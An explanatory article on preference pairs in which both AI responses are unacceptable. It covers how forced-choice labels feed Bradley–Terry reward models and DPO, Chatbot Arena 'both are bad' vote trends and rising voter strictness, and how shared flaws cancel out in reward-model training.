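# Preference labels when both assistant responses are unacceptable

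## What is a both-bad pair, and why is it a problem?

Developers of AI assistants rely heavily on comparisons to shape how their models behave. They have a model write two responses to a prompt and ask a human annotator which is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) describes a dataset of such comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected and published, and reprints some of the guidelines for its annotators. One example is a question about what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The first response gives 8pm and the second gives 10pm. Singapore is sixteen hours ahead of San Francisco in winter and fifteen in summer, so the right answer is 5am the next day in winter and 4am in summer. Both responses are off by at least six hours and miss the change of date.

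An annotator forced to choose could justify either response. 10pm is closer to the correct time, but under the same guidelines a complete tie goes to the shorter response, and 8pm is one character shorter. Either way, the dataset gains an entry that ranks one wrong time above another, with no indication that a person who trusted the preferred response would phone Singapore before dawn.

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses and a label for the better one. It is a *both-bad pair* when neither response meets the standard for an acceptable answer. In the Singapore case, NVIDIA's annotators could reject both responses because their form had a button for doing so, called a *neither option*. Many forms don't have one, so the annotator has to pick a response anyway. This is a *forced choice*, and the resulting label records only which response was less bad.

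### How a comparison becomes training data

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on good examples of the task, then samples two responses from it for each prompt and shows them to human labellers, who mark the one they prefer. Researchers call the model that produces the responses the *policy*.

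In NVIDIA's version, the data vendor Scale AI sent each task to three to five annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose one of seven buttons: slightly better, better or much better in either direction, plus the neither option. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" button because they wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. The team kept the three votes that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. It dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three votes differed widely and the 22% of samples whose average came out at zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

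At the end of this process, each pair has a *chosen response* and a *rejected response*. Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often not correct in any general sense, only preferred to the alternative shown. It may be clearer, safer, or just less incorrect. The word "chosen" can therefore mislead, because it sounds like approval.

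### Relative and absolute judgment

Two different questions are in play here. "Which of these is better?" calls for a *relative judgment*. "Is this one acceptable?" calls for an *absolute judgment*, a verdict on one response against a standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, write the difference down in a small model of a voter. The voter sees responses A and B with perceived qualities q_A and q_B, and carries an *acceptability threshold* r, the quality a response must reach before the voter accepts it. Then:

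- A beats B if q_A > q_B;
- both are bad if the larger of q_A and q_B is below r.

A preference label records which answer scored higher but omits whether either met the threshold for acceptability. Suppose an annotator uses a ten-point scale with a threshold of 5, and scores the answer "10pm" at 2 and "8pm" at 1. The pair is both-bad, but "10pm" still wins. Two good answers scored at 9 and 8 would produce the same kind of label, so someone who saw only the labels could not tell the two cases apart.

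A pair is therefore both-bad only by somebody's standard. Rho and Lee (2025) argue in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that the threshold for an acceptable response also depends on the prompt, and is higher for a factual question that demands precision than for a creative prompt. The user's purpose matters too. Somebody who only wants to know whether an office in Singapore is open at that hour would draw the right conclusion from either wrong answer.

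One reason developers don't simply ask for absolute judgments is that comparisons pick up differences that ratings miss. In NVIDIA's data, the two mostly agreed (the correlation between preference and difference in helpfulness rating was 0.90), but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings separately. So the records often contain information about how good each response is, but the usual training method doesn't use it.

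### The formula that turns comparisons into scores

The usual method rests on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a rule from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Give response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B. The model then sets the probability that a judge prefers A at

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose 10pm has a score of −4 and 8pm a score of −5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of annotators will prefer 10pm. Two correct answers, one a little clearer than the other, might have scores of 6 and 5. The difference is again 1, so the model makes the same prediction. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that adding the same constant to every score does not change any predicted preference. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning,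 and a negative score does not mean that a response is bad.

Developers use preference pairs, and the scores they yield, in three main ways:

- A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgments to give a response a numerical score. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula and then train the policy, by reinforcement learning, to produce responses that score highly.
- *DPO*, short for direct preference optimization, does without the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the pairs themselves, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.
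- *Best-of-N* leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score.

The problem is clearest in best-of-N sampling, which always returns the highest-scoring response. If the policy gives sixteen wrong answers when asked the time in Singapore, the system still returns one of them. Rho and Lee describe this as choosing the least bad of many unacceptable options.

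### Four kinds of both-bad pair

How much a model can learn from a both-bad pair depends on how the two responses fail. Sometimes they share a flaw, as in the Singapore pair, where both give the wrong hour and neither mentions the next day. No label on this pair can teach a model to include the date, because the preferred response omits it too. The label can only reflect the remaining differences between the responses, which here are two hours in the stated time and one character of text.

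In other pairs the flaws differ. Imagine that one response gives 5am in winter but places it on the same day, while the other has the day right and the hour wrong. An annotator now has to decide which mistake matters more, and that decision is worth recording. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the successor to NVIDIA's earlier dataset, give annotators a worked case about who won the Euro 2024 football final. One response names Spain, correctly, with the wrong date and the wrong city. The other has the date and city right but names England. The guidelines rank the first response higher despite its two errors, because the winner was what the user mainly wanted to know. (A lenient judge might even accept it, in which case the pair is not both-bad at all.)

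In a third kind of pair, one response is much worse than the other. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) use the example of finding the shortest path through a network. If the true length is 5, a path of length 8 is wrong, and a path of length 11 is more wrong. For biographies, they measure wrongness by the share of individual facts that retrieved Wikipedia passages support. A label on such a pair can show which way to improve even though both responses are wrong. Yao and colleagues concede that their measures are imperfect, and the Singapore pair suggests one way such a measure could mislead. The answer of 10pm is two hours closer to the truth but no more useful for planning a phone call.

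Finally, some pairs are so bad that ranking them is pointless. NVIDIA's guidelines put the Singapore pair here, so the four kinds overlap. Two responses in a language the user cannot read would also qualify. If the form requires a winner, the annotator picks one, but that choice may not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls this a "non-attitude", meaning that the annotator has no real preference and responds only because the task requires it. One sign is that the same person often answers differently when asked again. The paper rates such labels as having no signal and recommends excluding them or giving them less weight.

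A forced choice produces the same entry in all four cases, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. A developer who wants to treat the cases differently needs more information, such as a rating, a written reason or a second round of votes.

### What a both-bad pair is not

A tie is a relative judgment that two responses are about equally good, however good or bad they are. Two responses that both correctly give 5am the next day in winter are tied, for example. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment on each response, though one may still be worse than the other. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", along with one for preferring each answer. Without the "both are bad" button, a visitor who saw two wrong answers, 8pm and 10pm, might well press "tie", and that vote would look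 exactly like a vote on two correct answers.

A pair is also not both-bad merely because both responses could be improved. A response that converts a January time to 5am the next day without mentioning daylight saving could be more complete, but it answers the question. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, annotators must still state a preference between two such responses and use the neither option only for serious failures. In the later guidelines, Wang and colleagues allow the neither option only if both responses rate 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. Two responses rated 3 ("partially helpful") get an ordinary preference label. A developer with stricter standards could fairly call that pair both-bad too, so any count of both-bad pairs depends on the threshold used.

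### Three things to do with such a pair

A developer who finds a both-bad pair can discard it, keep it with its label, or have someone write a better response.

For the 2025 dataset, NVIDIA's researchers discarded every sample on which even one annotator had chosen the neither option. Yao and colleagues instead trained a model only on pairs of wrong answers, to see whether it would improve. Lambert also allows that a model can learn from well-labelled comparisons in which every response is incorrect. Rewriting takes more work, since someone has to know about the sixteen hours, the fifteen hours and the change of date, but it produces a correct response that can replace the chosen one.

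The best choice may depend on whether the pair will train a reward model or a policy. A reward model has to score whatever the policy produces, including poor responses, so an honest ranking of two poor responses is relevant, even if it doesn't show how good or bad either one is. The risk is more direct when the pair trains a policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that one part of the DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response and another lowers the probability of the rejected one. If 10pm is the chosen response in the Singapore pair, the first part trains the assistant towards a wrong answer.

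In evaluation, by contrast, failures are part of the result. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that did not change over time, and "both are bad" accounted for 17.1% of the votes on average. A leaderboard could drop those votes and still rank the models by the remaining ones, but its readers would not learn that the top model and its rival had often both failed.

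## How often are both responses bad, and is the verdict stable?

The 17.1% figure for Chatbot Arena is an average over fifteen and a half months, during which the rate varied a good deal. Chen and colleagues used the site's public voting log, which lists the two models, the vote and the time, along with details such as the prompt's language and the length of each answer. Their data run from 1 May 2023, two days after Arena added the "both are bad" button, to mid-August 2024, when the log ends.

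They kept only votes between two *frozen* models, meaning models whose version stays the same. These were 33 dated releases, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models with published weights. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could point to a different model from one month to the next. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairings of models. (A pairing is different from a preference pair. The same two models meet many times, each time with a new prompt and two new responses.)

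The share of votes for "both are bad" depended on which models were compared. It was 20.4% for the weakest third of pairings and 14.5% for the strongest third. It was 23.2% when both models had published weights and 13.0% when both were dated releases from OpenAI or Anthropic.

These shares of votes only roughly measure how often both responses are bad. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that visitors write their own prompts and can keep chatting until one model comes out ahead. A visitor who gets two useless answers but prefers one model after a follow-up question casts an ordinary vote for that model. The site also offers "tie" and "both are bad" to "those who are unsure", so some people may choose "both are bad" because they are undecided.

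### The same models, judged more harshly

The site-wide share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed between May 2023 (19.4%) and August 2024 (20.6%), even though the models improved. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model drawn from the August 2024 votes would score about 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 votes. Better models should have led to fewer "both are bad" votes, unless something else was pushing the rate up.

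To find out, they estimated how the rate changed within each pairing:

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot (\text{months since May 2023}) + \text{error}$$

BothBad is 1 if the voter pressed the button and 0 otherwise. The term α_p is a separate constant for each pairing p, called a *fixed effect*. It accounts for how good the two models are, so β depends only on how votes on the same two models changed over time. The estimate for β is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. For January to August 2024 alone, the estimate is 1.91.

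The rise is visible without fitting a regression. Fourteen pairings had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. One of them, gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, was among the strongest pairings available in 2023.

The direction of this change is better established than its size. 92% of the votes were cast in 2024, and the median vote was on a pairing judged over only about two months. A steady rise of 1.71 points a month would total about 26 points over fifteen months, but the month-by-month estimates put August 2024 only 17.8 points above May 2023. Among the few pairings used for at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

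### Voters rejected more but ranked the same

In the voter model that Chen and colleagues use, more "both are bad" votes don't necessarily mean a higher threshold r. Suppose a voter with a threshold of 5 rates response A 5.5 and response B 4, and so votes for A. If the threshold later rises to 6, the voter will vote "both are bad" on the same two responses. The vote also changes if the threshold stays at 5 but the voter reads more closely, spots a mistake in A and lowers its rating to 4.5. Or A itself may have got worse, perhaps because the prompt was harder or somebody had changed the model's settings. The recorded vote is the same in all three cases. Chen and colleagues call a voter "pickier" if either the threshold or the scrutiny has gone up, and they don't claim to know which.

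A is better than B in every version of the example, so a voter can become much harder to please without changing their mind about which response is better. Under the voter model, the overall ranking could still change. A higher threshold turns some decisive votes (votes for one response) into rejections, and if those were mainly votes for the stronger model, its share of the remaining decisive votes would fall.

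In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, and the estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points a month. Allowing for sampling error, the share could have moved by at most about 1.9 points in either direction over the period, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, and the share of ties stayed level.

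In the early months of the 2023 data, when there were few votes and few models, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level before settling. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore comes mostly from 2024.

### Harder prompts, altered models or a new web page?

Since the models were fixed, the rise had to come from the prompts, the way the site ran the models, the site itself or the voters. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate on many subsets of the votes to test these possibilities. The table gives some of the results.

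| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairings | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for prompt language, code, maths and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts, one turn only | 1.30 |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Two models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the web page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the web page | 1.03 |
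| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pairing, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A shift toward harder questions seems to explain little of the trend. The log contains no prompt text, but it includes seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned to every prompt by the same criteria. Adjusting for these tags barely changed the trend, which also remained among easy prompts alone.

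Prompts could still have become harder in ways the tags miss. Chen and colleagues calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the rise. That figure depends on how much of the variation in votes they assume a full description of the prompts could explain. If it could explain 23%, about twelve times what the measured features explain, hidden differences would only have to matter as much as the measured ones. That share seems high, but nobody can rule it out without reading the prompts.

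A frozen model can also behave differently if its operator gives it new instructions or a lower length limit. These changes would often affect the length of its answers, so the researchers looked for models whose answers stayed about the same length and found only eight among the forty they checked. The trend was smaller for pairings of these eight models, but still clear. This check would miss a change that made answers worse without changing their length.

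The web page's source code changed 56 times during the period, eleven times substantially. If a redesign had led people to click "both are bad" more often, the rate should have jumped on those dates. The jumps averaged 1.6 points in size, no more than on 36 arbitrary dates used for comparison. However, daily traffic rose by about 30% on 7 August 2024, in the last week of the log, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped at the same time. Dropping that week lowers the overall trend from 1.71 to 1.56.

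### Experienced voters and newcomers

A site's average verdict can get harsher because different people start voting, even if no individual becomes stricter. For example, enthusiasts might arrive early and sceptics later. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared each of 24,508 voters, all of whom appeared over at least a month, with their own earlier votes. The rise was as large as in the full data. The most demanding test compared the same voter's verdicts on the same two models more than a month apart. It also showed a rise, of 2.30 points a month, but this estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.68) because only 11,642 votes qualified.

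Newcomers became harsher too. By August 2024, a person's first recorded vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pairing in May 2023. These people had no earlier recorded votes on Arena, so practice on the site is unlikely to explain the increase. Chen and colleagues suggest that newcomers had got used to better AI elsewhere and expected more.

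If so, the adjustment must be slow. Arena picks models at random from the voter's point of view, so some voters happen to see a very strong model just before a weaker pair, and they were no harsher on that pair. The explanation is plausible, but the log doesn't record which other AI systems a voter had used. The average strength of the models on Arena also rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the votes equally well.

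The log can't identify the same voter with certainty. It uses a code derived from the voter's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Several people in one office can share an address, and one person can vote from several. Later newcomers may also have differed from early ones in more than their experience of AI. The data end in August 2024, before any of today's models existed, so voters may since have become pickier still, or the rise may have levelled off.

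### Correcting for the drift

If voters reject every fixed model more often as time passes, a developer can measure that shift on some models and subtract it from others. Chen and colleagues tried this on eighteen frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they:

1. set aside every pairing that included it;
2. used the remaining pairings to estimate how far the "both are bad" rate had moved in each month;
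3. subtracted those monthly movements from the votes on the model's own pairings, and estimated the trend again.

Suppose voters reject a model's answers 5 points more often in March than in January, and reject the other frozen models' answers 4 points more often. The correction attributes 4 points to the general shift, leaving 1 point that may be specific to the model.

Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen models, by an average of 1.40 points a month. Anyone who tracked those models separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend.

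This method works whatever caused the shift, so its success doesn't show that the voters were responsible. It would also remove the effect of prompts becoming harder for every model at once. The evidence that voters were responsible comes from the tests of individual voters and newcomers. A stricter anchor would reuse the same prompts and saved answers, which would also hold the task fixed.

The drift matters for training because a developer may combine labels from several years. An answer that people accepted in 2023 would have been more likely to get a "both are bad" in 2024, so the same label represents a different standard in each year. Developers should subtract the drift when checking whether a model has changed, but should probably leave it in when measuring whether today's users are satisfied, since a higher standard may reflect what people now need.

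### Three annotators relabel an older dataset

Thresholds also differ between people who judge the same responses at the same time. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on a small relabelling exercise from 2024 that gives some idea of how they differ. The exercise used Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. One part of the dataset concerns helpfulness and the other harmlessness, and the original annotators had no way to reject both responses.

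Three new annotators reviewed 160 of these pairs and could say that the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad. To select the pairs, the researchers scored the dataset with eight reward models and sorted the pairs into four groups by how many models agreed with the original label. They took 20 helpfulness pairs and 20 harmlessness pairs from each group. This guaranteed that the sample included pairs with disputed labels, so the share of both-bad pairs in the sample can't serve as an estimate for the whole dataset.

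The "both are bad" labels were concentrated in the harmlessness part, especially where few of the reward models' rankings matched the original label. Annotators also agreed more often in the harmlessness part than in the helpfulness part. That makes sense, since it is easier to agree that two sets of instructions for cheating on an exam are unacceptable than on which list of things to do in San Diego is better.

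Yeh and colleagues then took the pairs in which annotators agreed that both responses were bad and sorted them by problem. In 39% of these pairs, both responses contained harmful suggestions, such as a workable way to kill birds. In 36%, both contained misinformation or wandered off the subject. They attributed the remaining 25% to differences in what people look for in a response, such as how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

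Yeh and colleagues trace 37% of the disagreement between annotators to different thresholds. Typically, one annotator called both responses bad (or both good) while another preferred one of them. For example, two responses might both fail to give useful tips for meeting new people, but one annotator might still like the wording of one. In the voter model, these annotators see much the same quality but have different values of r.

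Yeh and colleagues conclude that the original annotators, who had no "both are bad" button, had to choose at random or on trivial details. The relabelling isn't quite enough to show this. It identifies pairs with no acceptable response, but one of two harmful responses can still be clearly worse, and an annotator could have chosen the milder one for that reason. When the researchers built HH-Clean, a cleaned version of the dataset, they removed the groups with the highest share of pairs in which neither response was acceptable.

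### Rates from 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from studies that are smaller and less careful than the one on Chatbot Arena. The closest match is a public comparison that Huang, Wang and colleagues ran in October 2026 (*RSI Arena*, 2026). Visitors to a conference and a website compared answers from ten assistants, each trained by a different AI system from the same base model, without knowing which assistant wrote which answer. They had the same voting buttons as on Chatbot Arena. Of 1,291 accepted votes, 1,003 picked a winner, 159 were ties and 129 (10.0%) were "both are bad".

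The figures of 17% in 2024 and 10% more recently don't establish that the rate has fallen. Huang and colleagues threw out 394 votes, mostly to exclude people who hadn't had time to read both answers or whose votes looked unreliable. Visitors could also take a question from a prepared list, which a language model had filtered for quality, instead of writing one. They were attending a conference on language models, so they don't represent the general public. Any of these could move the rate by several points, as could differences between the models.

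Among experts who compared AI-generated research ideas, the rates were much lower. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), the six best-ranked models were involved in "both bad" verdicts on overall quality 0.4% of the time, and the six worst-ranked 4.5% of the time. The task and form were the same for both groups, so a single overall rate would depend heavily on which models the organisers included.

The wording of the buttons also matters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard with four options: left, right, "both good" and "both bad", with no plain "tie". Somebody who finds two answers equally mediocre can call it a tie on Chatbot Arena, but on Scale AI's site they have to choose between "both good" and "both bad". The site also interrupts people's own conversations to ask for a comparison, which they can decline before seeing the answers. Instructions matter too.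 NVIDIA's annotators had a rule for when to use the neither option, whereas Chatbot Arena's visitors decide for themselves what counts as bad.

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena (2025), released about 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, with "both bad" as one of the recorded outcomes. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue the conversation after they vote. If they rejected both answers, the site brings in two new models and gives each of them one of the rejected answers as part of the conversation so far. About 30% of the votes came from these later rounds. A "both bad" vote in a later round means something slightly different from one on a fresh question, because the models may have had to recover from another model's mistake.

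The share of votes without a winner also varies with which models are paired. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) counted ties and "both are bad" votes together on Chatbot Arena. They made up 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between two versions of the same model.

Related models might produce more both-bad pairs because their failures can overlap more. Suppose that two models each give an unacceptable answer to 30% of prompts. Both will fail on 9% of prompts (0.3 × 0.3) if their failures are independent, but on 30% if they always fail on the same prompts. Training data often consists of pairs of responses from a single policy, which probably share more weaknesses than responses from two companies' models do. A developer therefore can't assume that Arena's rate applies to their own data, and would do better to have people judge a sample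 of it.

Using AI judges for that job would be cheaper, but they may not detect the same failures as people. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make videos by writing code, compared human verdicts with scores from three panels of AI judges. People and AI judges ranked the nine systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Yet the AI judges gave nearly the same average score to pairs that people had called "both bad" (3.81) as to pairs in which people had picked a winner (3.83). This result may not carry over from video to chat, though the ranking on Chatbot Arena also held steady while the verdict on acceptability changed.

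Most leaderboards don't use the "both are bad" verdict when they compute scores. Huang and colleagues count it as a tie, entering half a win for each model in the Bradley–Terry formula.

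## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model learn from two bad responses?

To train a reward model, a developer adjusts its scores until the Bradley–Terry formula gives a high probability to the choices that annotators made. For one preference pair, let r_w be the score of the chosen response, r_l the score of the rejected response, and d the difference r_w − r_l. The *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, is

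$$L = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(d).$$

For the Singapore pair, where 10pm is the chosen response, the loss is calculated from the difference between the two scores and doesn't use the correct time. If the reward model scores both answers at 0, it gives the label a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training widens the difference to 1 in favor of 10pm, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

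The *gradient* of the loss determines how each training step changes the model. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write it as a product of two factors:

$$\nabla L = (\mathrm{sigmoid}(d) - 1)\,\nabla(r_w - r_l).$$

The size of the first factor is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the chosen response is 3 points ahead, so training changes the model less as the probability it assigns to the label rises. The second factor is the direction that moves the model's parameters to widen the gap between the scores. Both factors depend only on how the two responses differ.

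### Why a score of zero means nothing

A constant c added to both scores drops out of the loss, just as it drops out of the predicted preferences:

$$(r_w + c) - (r_l + c) = r_w - r_l.$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 fit a label as well as −1 and −2, with a loss of 0.31 in both cases, so a score of zero does not mark a boundary between good and bad responses.

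The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write this offset as c(x) for a prompt x in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. If the best answer about Singapore scores 3 and the best answer about a football final scores 2, the labels provide no evidence that the first answer is better. A trained network still produces an offset for every prompt, but the offset comes from its initial weights and from whatever the prompts have in common.

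One way to link the prompts is to compare responses to different prompts, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) consider in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Enough of these comparisons would leave only one undetermined constant for the whole dataset. Even then, no score would mark where responses become acceptable. Some reward models fix that point, but they need information that an ordinary preference label doesn't contain.

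What the score does measure is easiest to see in a special case. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come from two separate pools and a developer draws from each pool independently. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry score of a response y is then

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\text{share of } y \text{ among chosen responses}}{\text{share of } y \text{ among rejected responses}},$$

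up to the usual constant. If 10pm makes up 60% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, its score is log 3, or 1.1. If 8pm makes up the rest of both pools, its score is log 0.5, or −0.7. The correct answer, 5am the next day, never came up, so the formula gives it no score at all. Any score that the reward model assigns to it must come from other prompts.

### A flaw that both responses share cancels out

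The simplest reward model gives a weight to each trait of a response and adds up the weighted traits. Sun and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry training of such a model is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' traits. If both responses have a trait in equal measure, the difference is zero, so the pair doesn't change that trait's weight.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. Response A sets out its working but arrives at 398. Response B just gives 398, and response C just gives 408. The reward model looks at two traits, "working" and "wrong", each of which is 1 if present and 0 if not. Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 1, so each training step moves the weights by

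$$(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(d)) \times (\text{traits of chosen} - \text{traits of rejected}).$$

An annotator reasonably prefers A to B, since a reader can at least find the mistake in A. The scores are equal, so the first factor is 0.5. The responses differ by 1 in "working" and by 0 in "wrong", so the weight for "working" rises to 0.5 and the weight for "wrong" stays at 0. Response A now scores 0.5, while the correct response C scores 0, the same as the wrong response B.

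The table continues the example with two training steps on a pair in which C beats B.

| Training step | Weight of "working" | Weight of "wrong" | Score of A (wrong, with working) | Score of B (wrong) | Score of C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A over B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C over B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C over B again | 0.5 | −0.88 | −0.38 | −0.88 | 0 |

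One pair of C over B only brings C level with A. A second pair moves C above A, although this step is smaller than the first because the model already scores C 0.5 above B. In this example, A-over-B pairs change only the first weight and C-over-B pairs change only the second, and the steps shrink by the same amounts for both. The correct answer therefore comes out ahead only if the dataset has more C-over-B pairs than A-over-B pairs. Every "A over B" label is accurate, but the model ranks A too high when there are too many of these pairs relative to pairs that contain a correct answer.

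Comparing C directly with A is quicker but can push A below B. If this comparison follows the first A-over-B pair, it lowers the weight of "working" to −0.12 and the weight of "wrong" to −0.62. C now scores well above A, as it should, but A (−0.74) has fallen below B (−0.62). This happens because C was correct and also had no working, and the update lowered both weights by the same amount, so separating the two traits takes both kinds of comparison.

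### From two traits to a neural network

Real reward models use a language model to turn the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, instead of a list of traits. A final layer then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Xie and colleagues show that the gradient for this final layer is proportional to the difference between the two responses' representations, so whatever the representations have in common cancels out of that gradient, as in the example.

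In the deeper layers, the cancellation is only approximate. Two wrong answers rarely have the same flaw in the same place, and a network may represent 398 in the middle of a calculation differently from 398 on its own. Training the network to prefer A over B can then change how it scores mistakes in general, and the size and direction of that change are unintended.

The more important difference is that a network applies what it learns from one prompt to others. It has to, because there are so few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 labels, far too few to estimate N separate scores. The reward model can score responses only because they have features in common. If it has learned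 to penalise arithmetic mistakes from prompts where one response was right and the other wrong, it will apply that penalty to A, even though it learned nothing about mistakes from the A–B pair.

Experiments can show whether reward models learn a strong enough penalty, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report one close to the example in *Patterning in Practice*. They trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public set of preference pairs, and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that contains every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The model picked the correct response 87.6% of the time when that response had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and only 42.4%, worse than guessing, when the wrong response had the richer style.

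They also retrained the model on the same pairs with new weights. For each pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's loss on each part of RM-Bench, then solved for the weights that would reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy on the hardest part rose from 42.4% to 56.6% without new labels. So the dataset did contain comparisons that favoured substance over style, but the others had outweighed them, much as A-over-B pairs can outweigh C-over-B pairs. However, accuracy fell by 14 points where style and correctness agreed, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. They also tuned the weights to RM-Bench, the same benchmark they used to measure the gain, and the retrained model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark. These results don't show how much of the original bias came from both-bad pairs.

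Xie and colleagues found that, among pairs the model misjudges equally badly, those with similar representations produce much smaller updates. Two answers that make the same mistake in nearly the same words will therefore change the model little, which limits the harm. But a correct program and a copy with one faulty line will also change it little, even though pairs like this teach a model what makes an answer wrong.

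NormBT gives more weight to pairs whose two responses have similar representations. It raised accuracy on the reasoning part of one benchmark by over five points. If a dataset has many pairs of nearly identical bad responses, NormBT would give those more weight too, so it makes most sense where the labels on close pairs are reliable.

### When good and bad responses never meet

Suppose a prompt has two good responses and two bad ones, and annotators compare good only with good and bad only with bad. If the good responses score 3 and 2, scores of −1 and −2 for the bad ones fit the labels well, and scores of 11 and 10 fit equally well. Adding a constant to both scores in one group doesn't change the fit, so the labels don't determine which group is better.

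Statisticians treat the responses as points in a graph, with a line between any two that someone has compared. The scores are comparable only if the graph is *connected*, meaning that a path of lines joins every pair of points. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a connected graph when ranking the models on Chatbot Arena. That assumption is safe for models that are compared thousands of times, but less safe for the responses in a preference dataset.

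A single comparison between the groups is enough to connect them. But if the good response wins every such comparison, the fit keeps improving as the reward gap widens, so the labels determine which group is better but not by how much.

Connectivity is also a matter of degree. Pukdee and colleagues measure it by looking for two reward functions, f and g, that are hard to tell apart on the training pairs but disagree about the responses that matter later:

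$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{variance of } (f - g) \text{ over test responses}}.$$

Here Δf is the gap between f's values for the two responses in a pair, and "inf" means the smallest value the ratio can approach. If λ is zero, two reward functions can make identical predictions on every training pair and still rank new responses differently. The paper's bound on the error in the learned gaps is proportional to 1/λ.

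The shared flaw is an example of this. If a dataset contains only pairs of A over B, two reward functions that differ only in their weight for "wrong" make the same predictions on every pair, so λ is zero. Now suppose one pair in ten is C over B. If both traits vary equally and independently among the test responses, λ is a fifth of what an even split would give, and the error bound is five times as loose.

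Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on four real, public datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested all four models on responses from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The margin in the table is the typical gap between the scores of two responses.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
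| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
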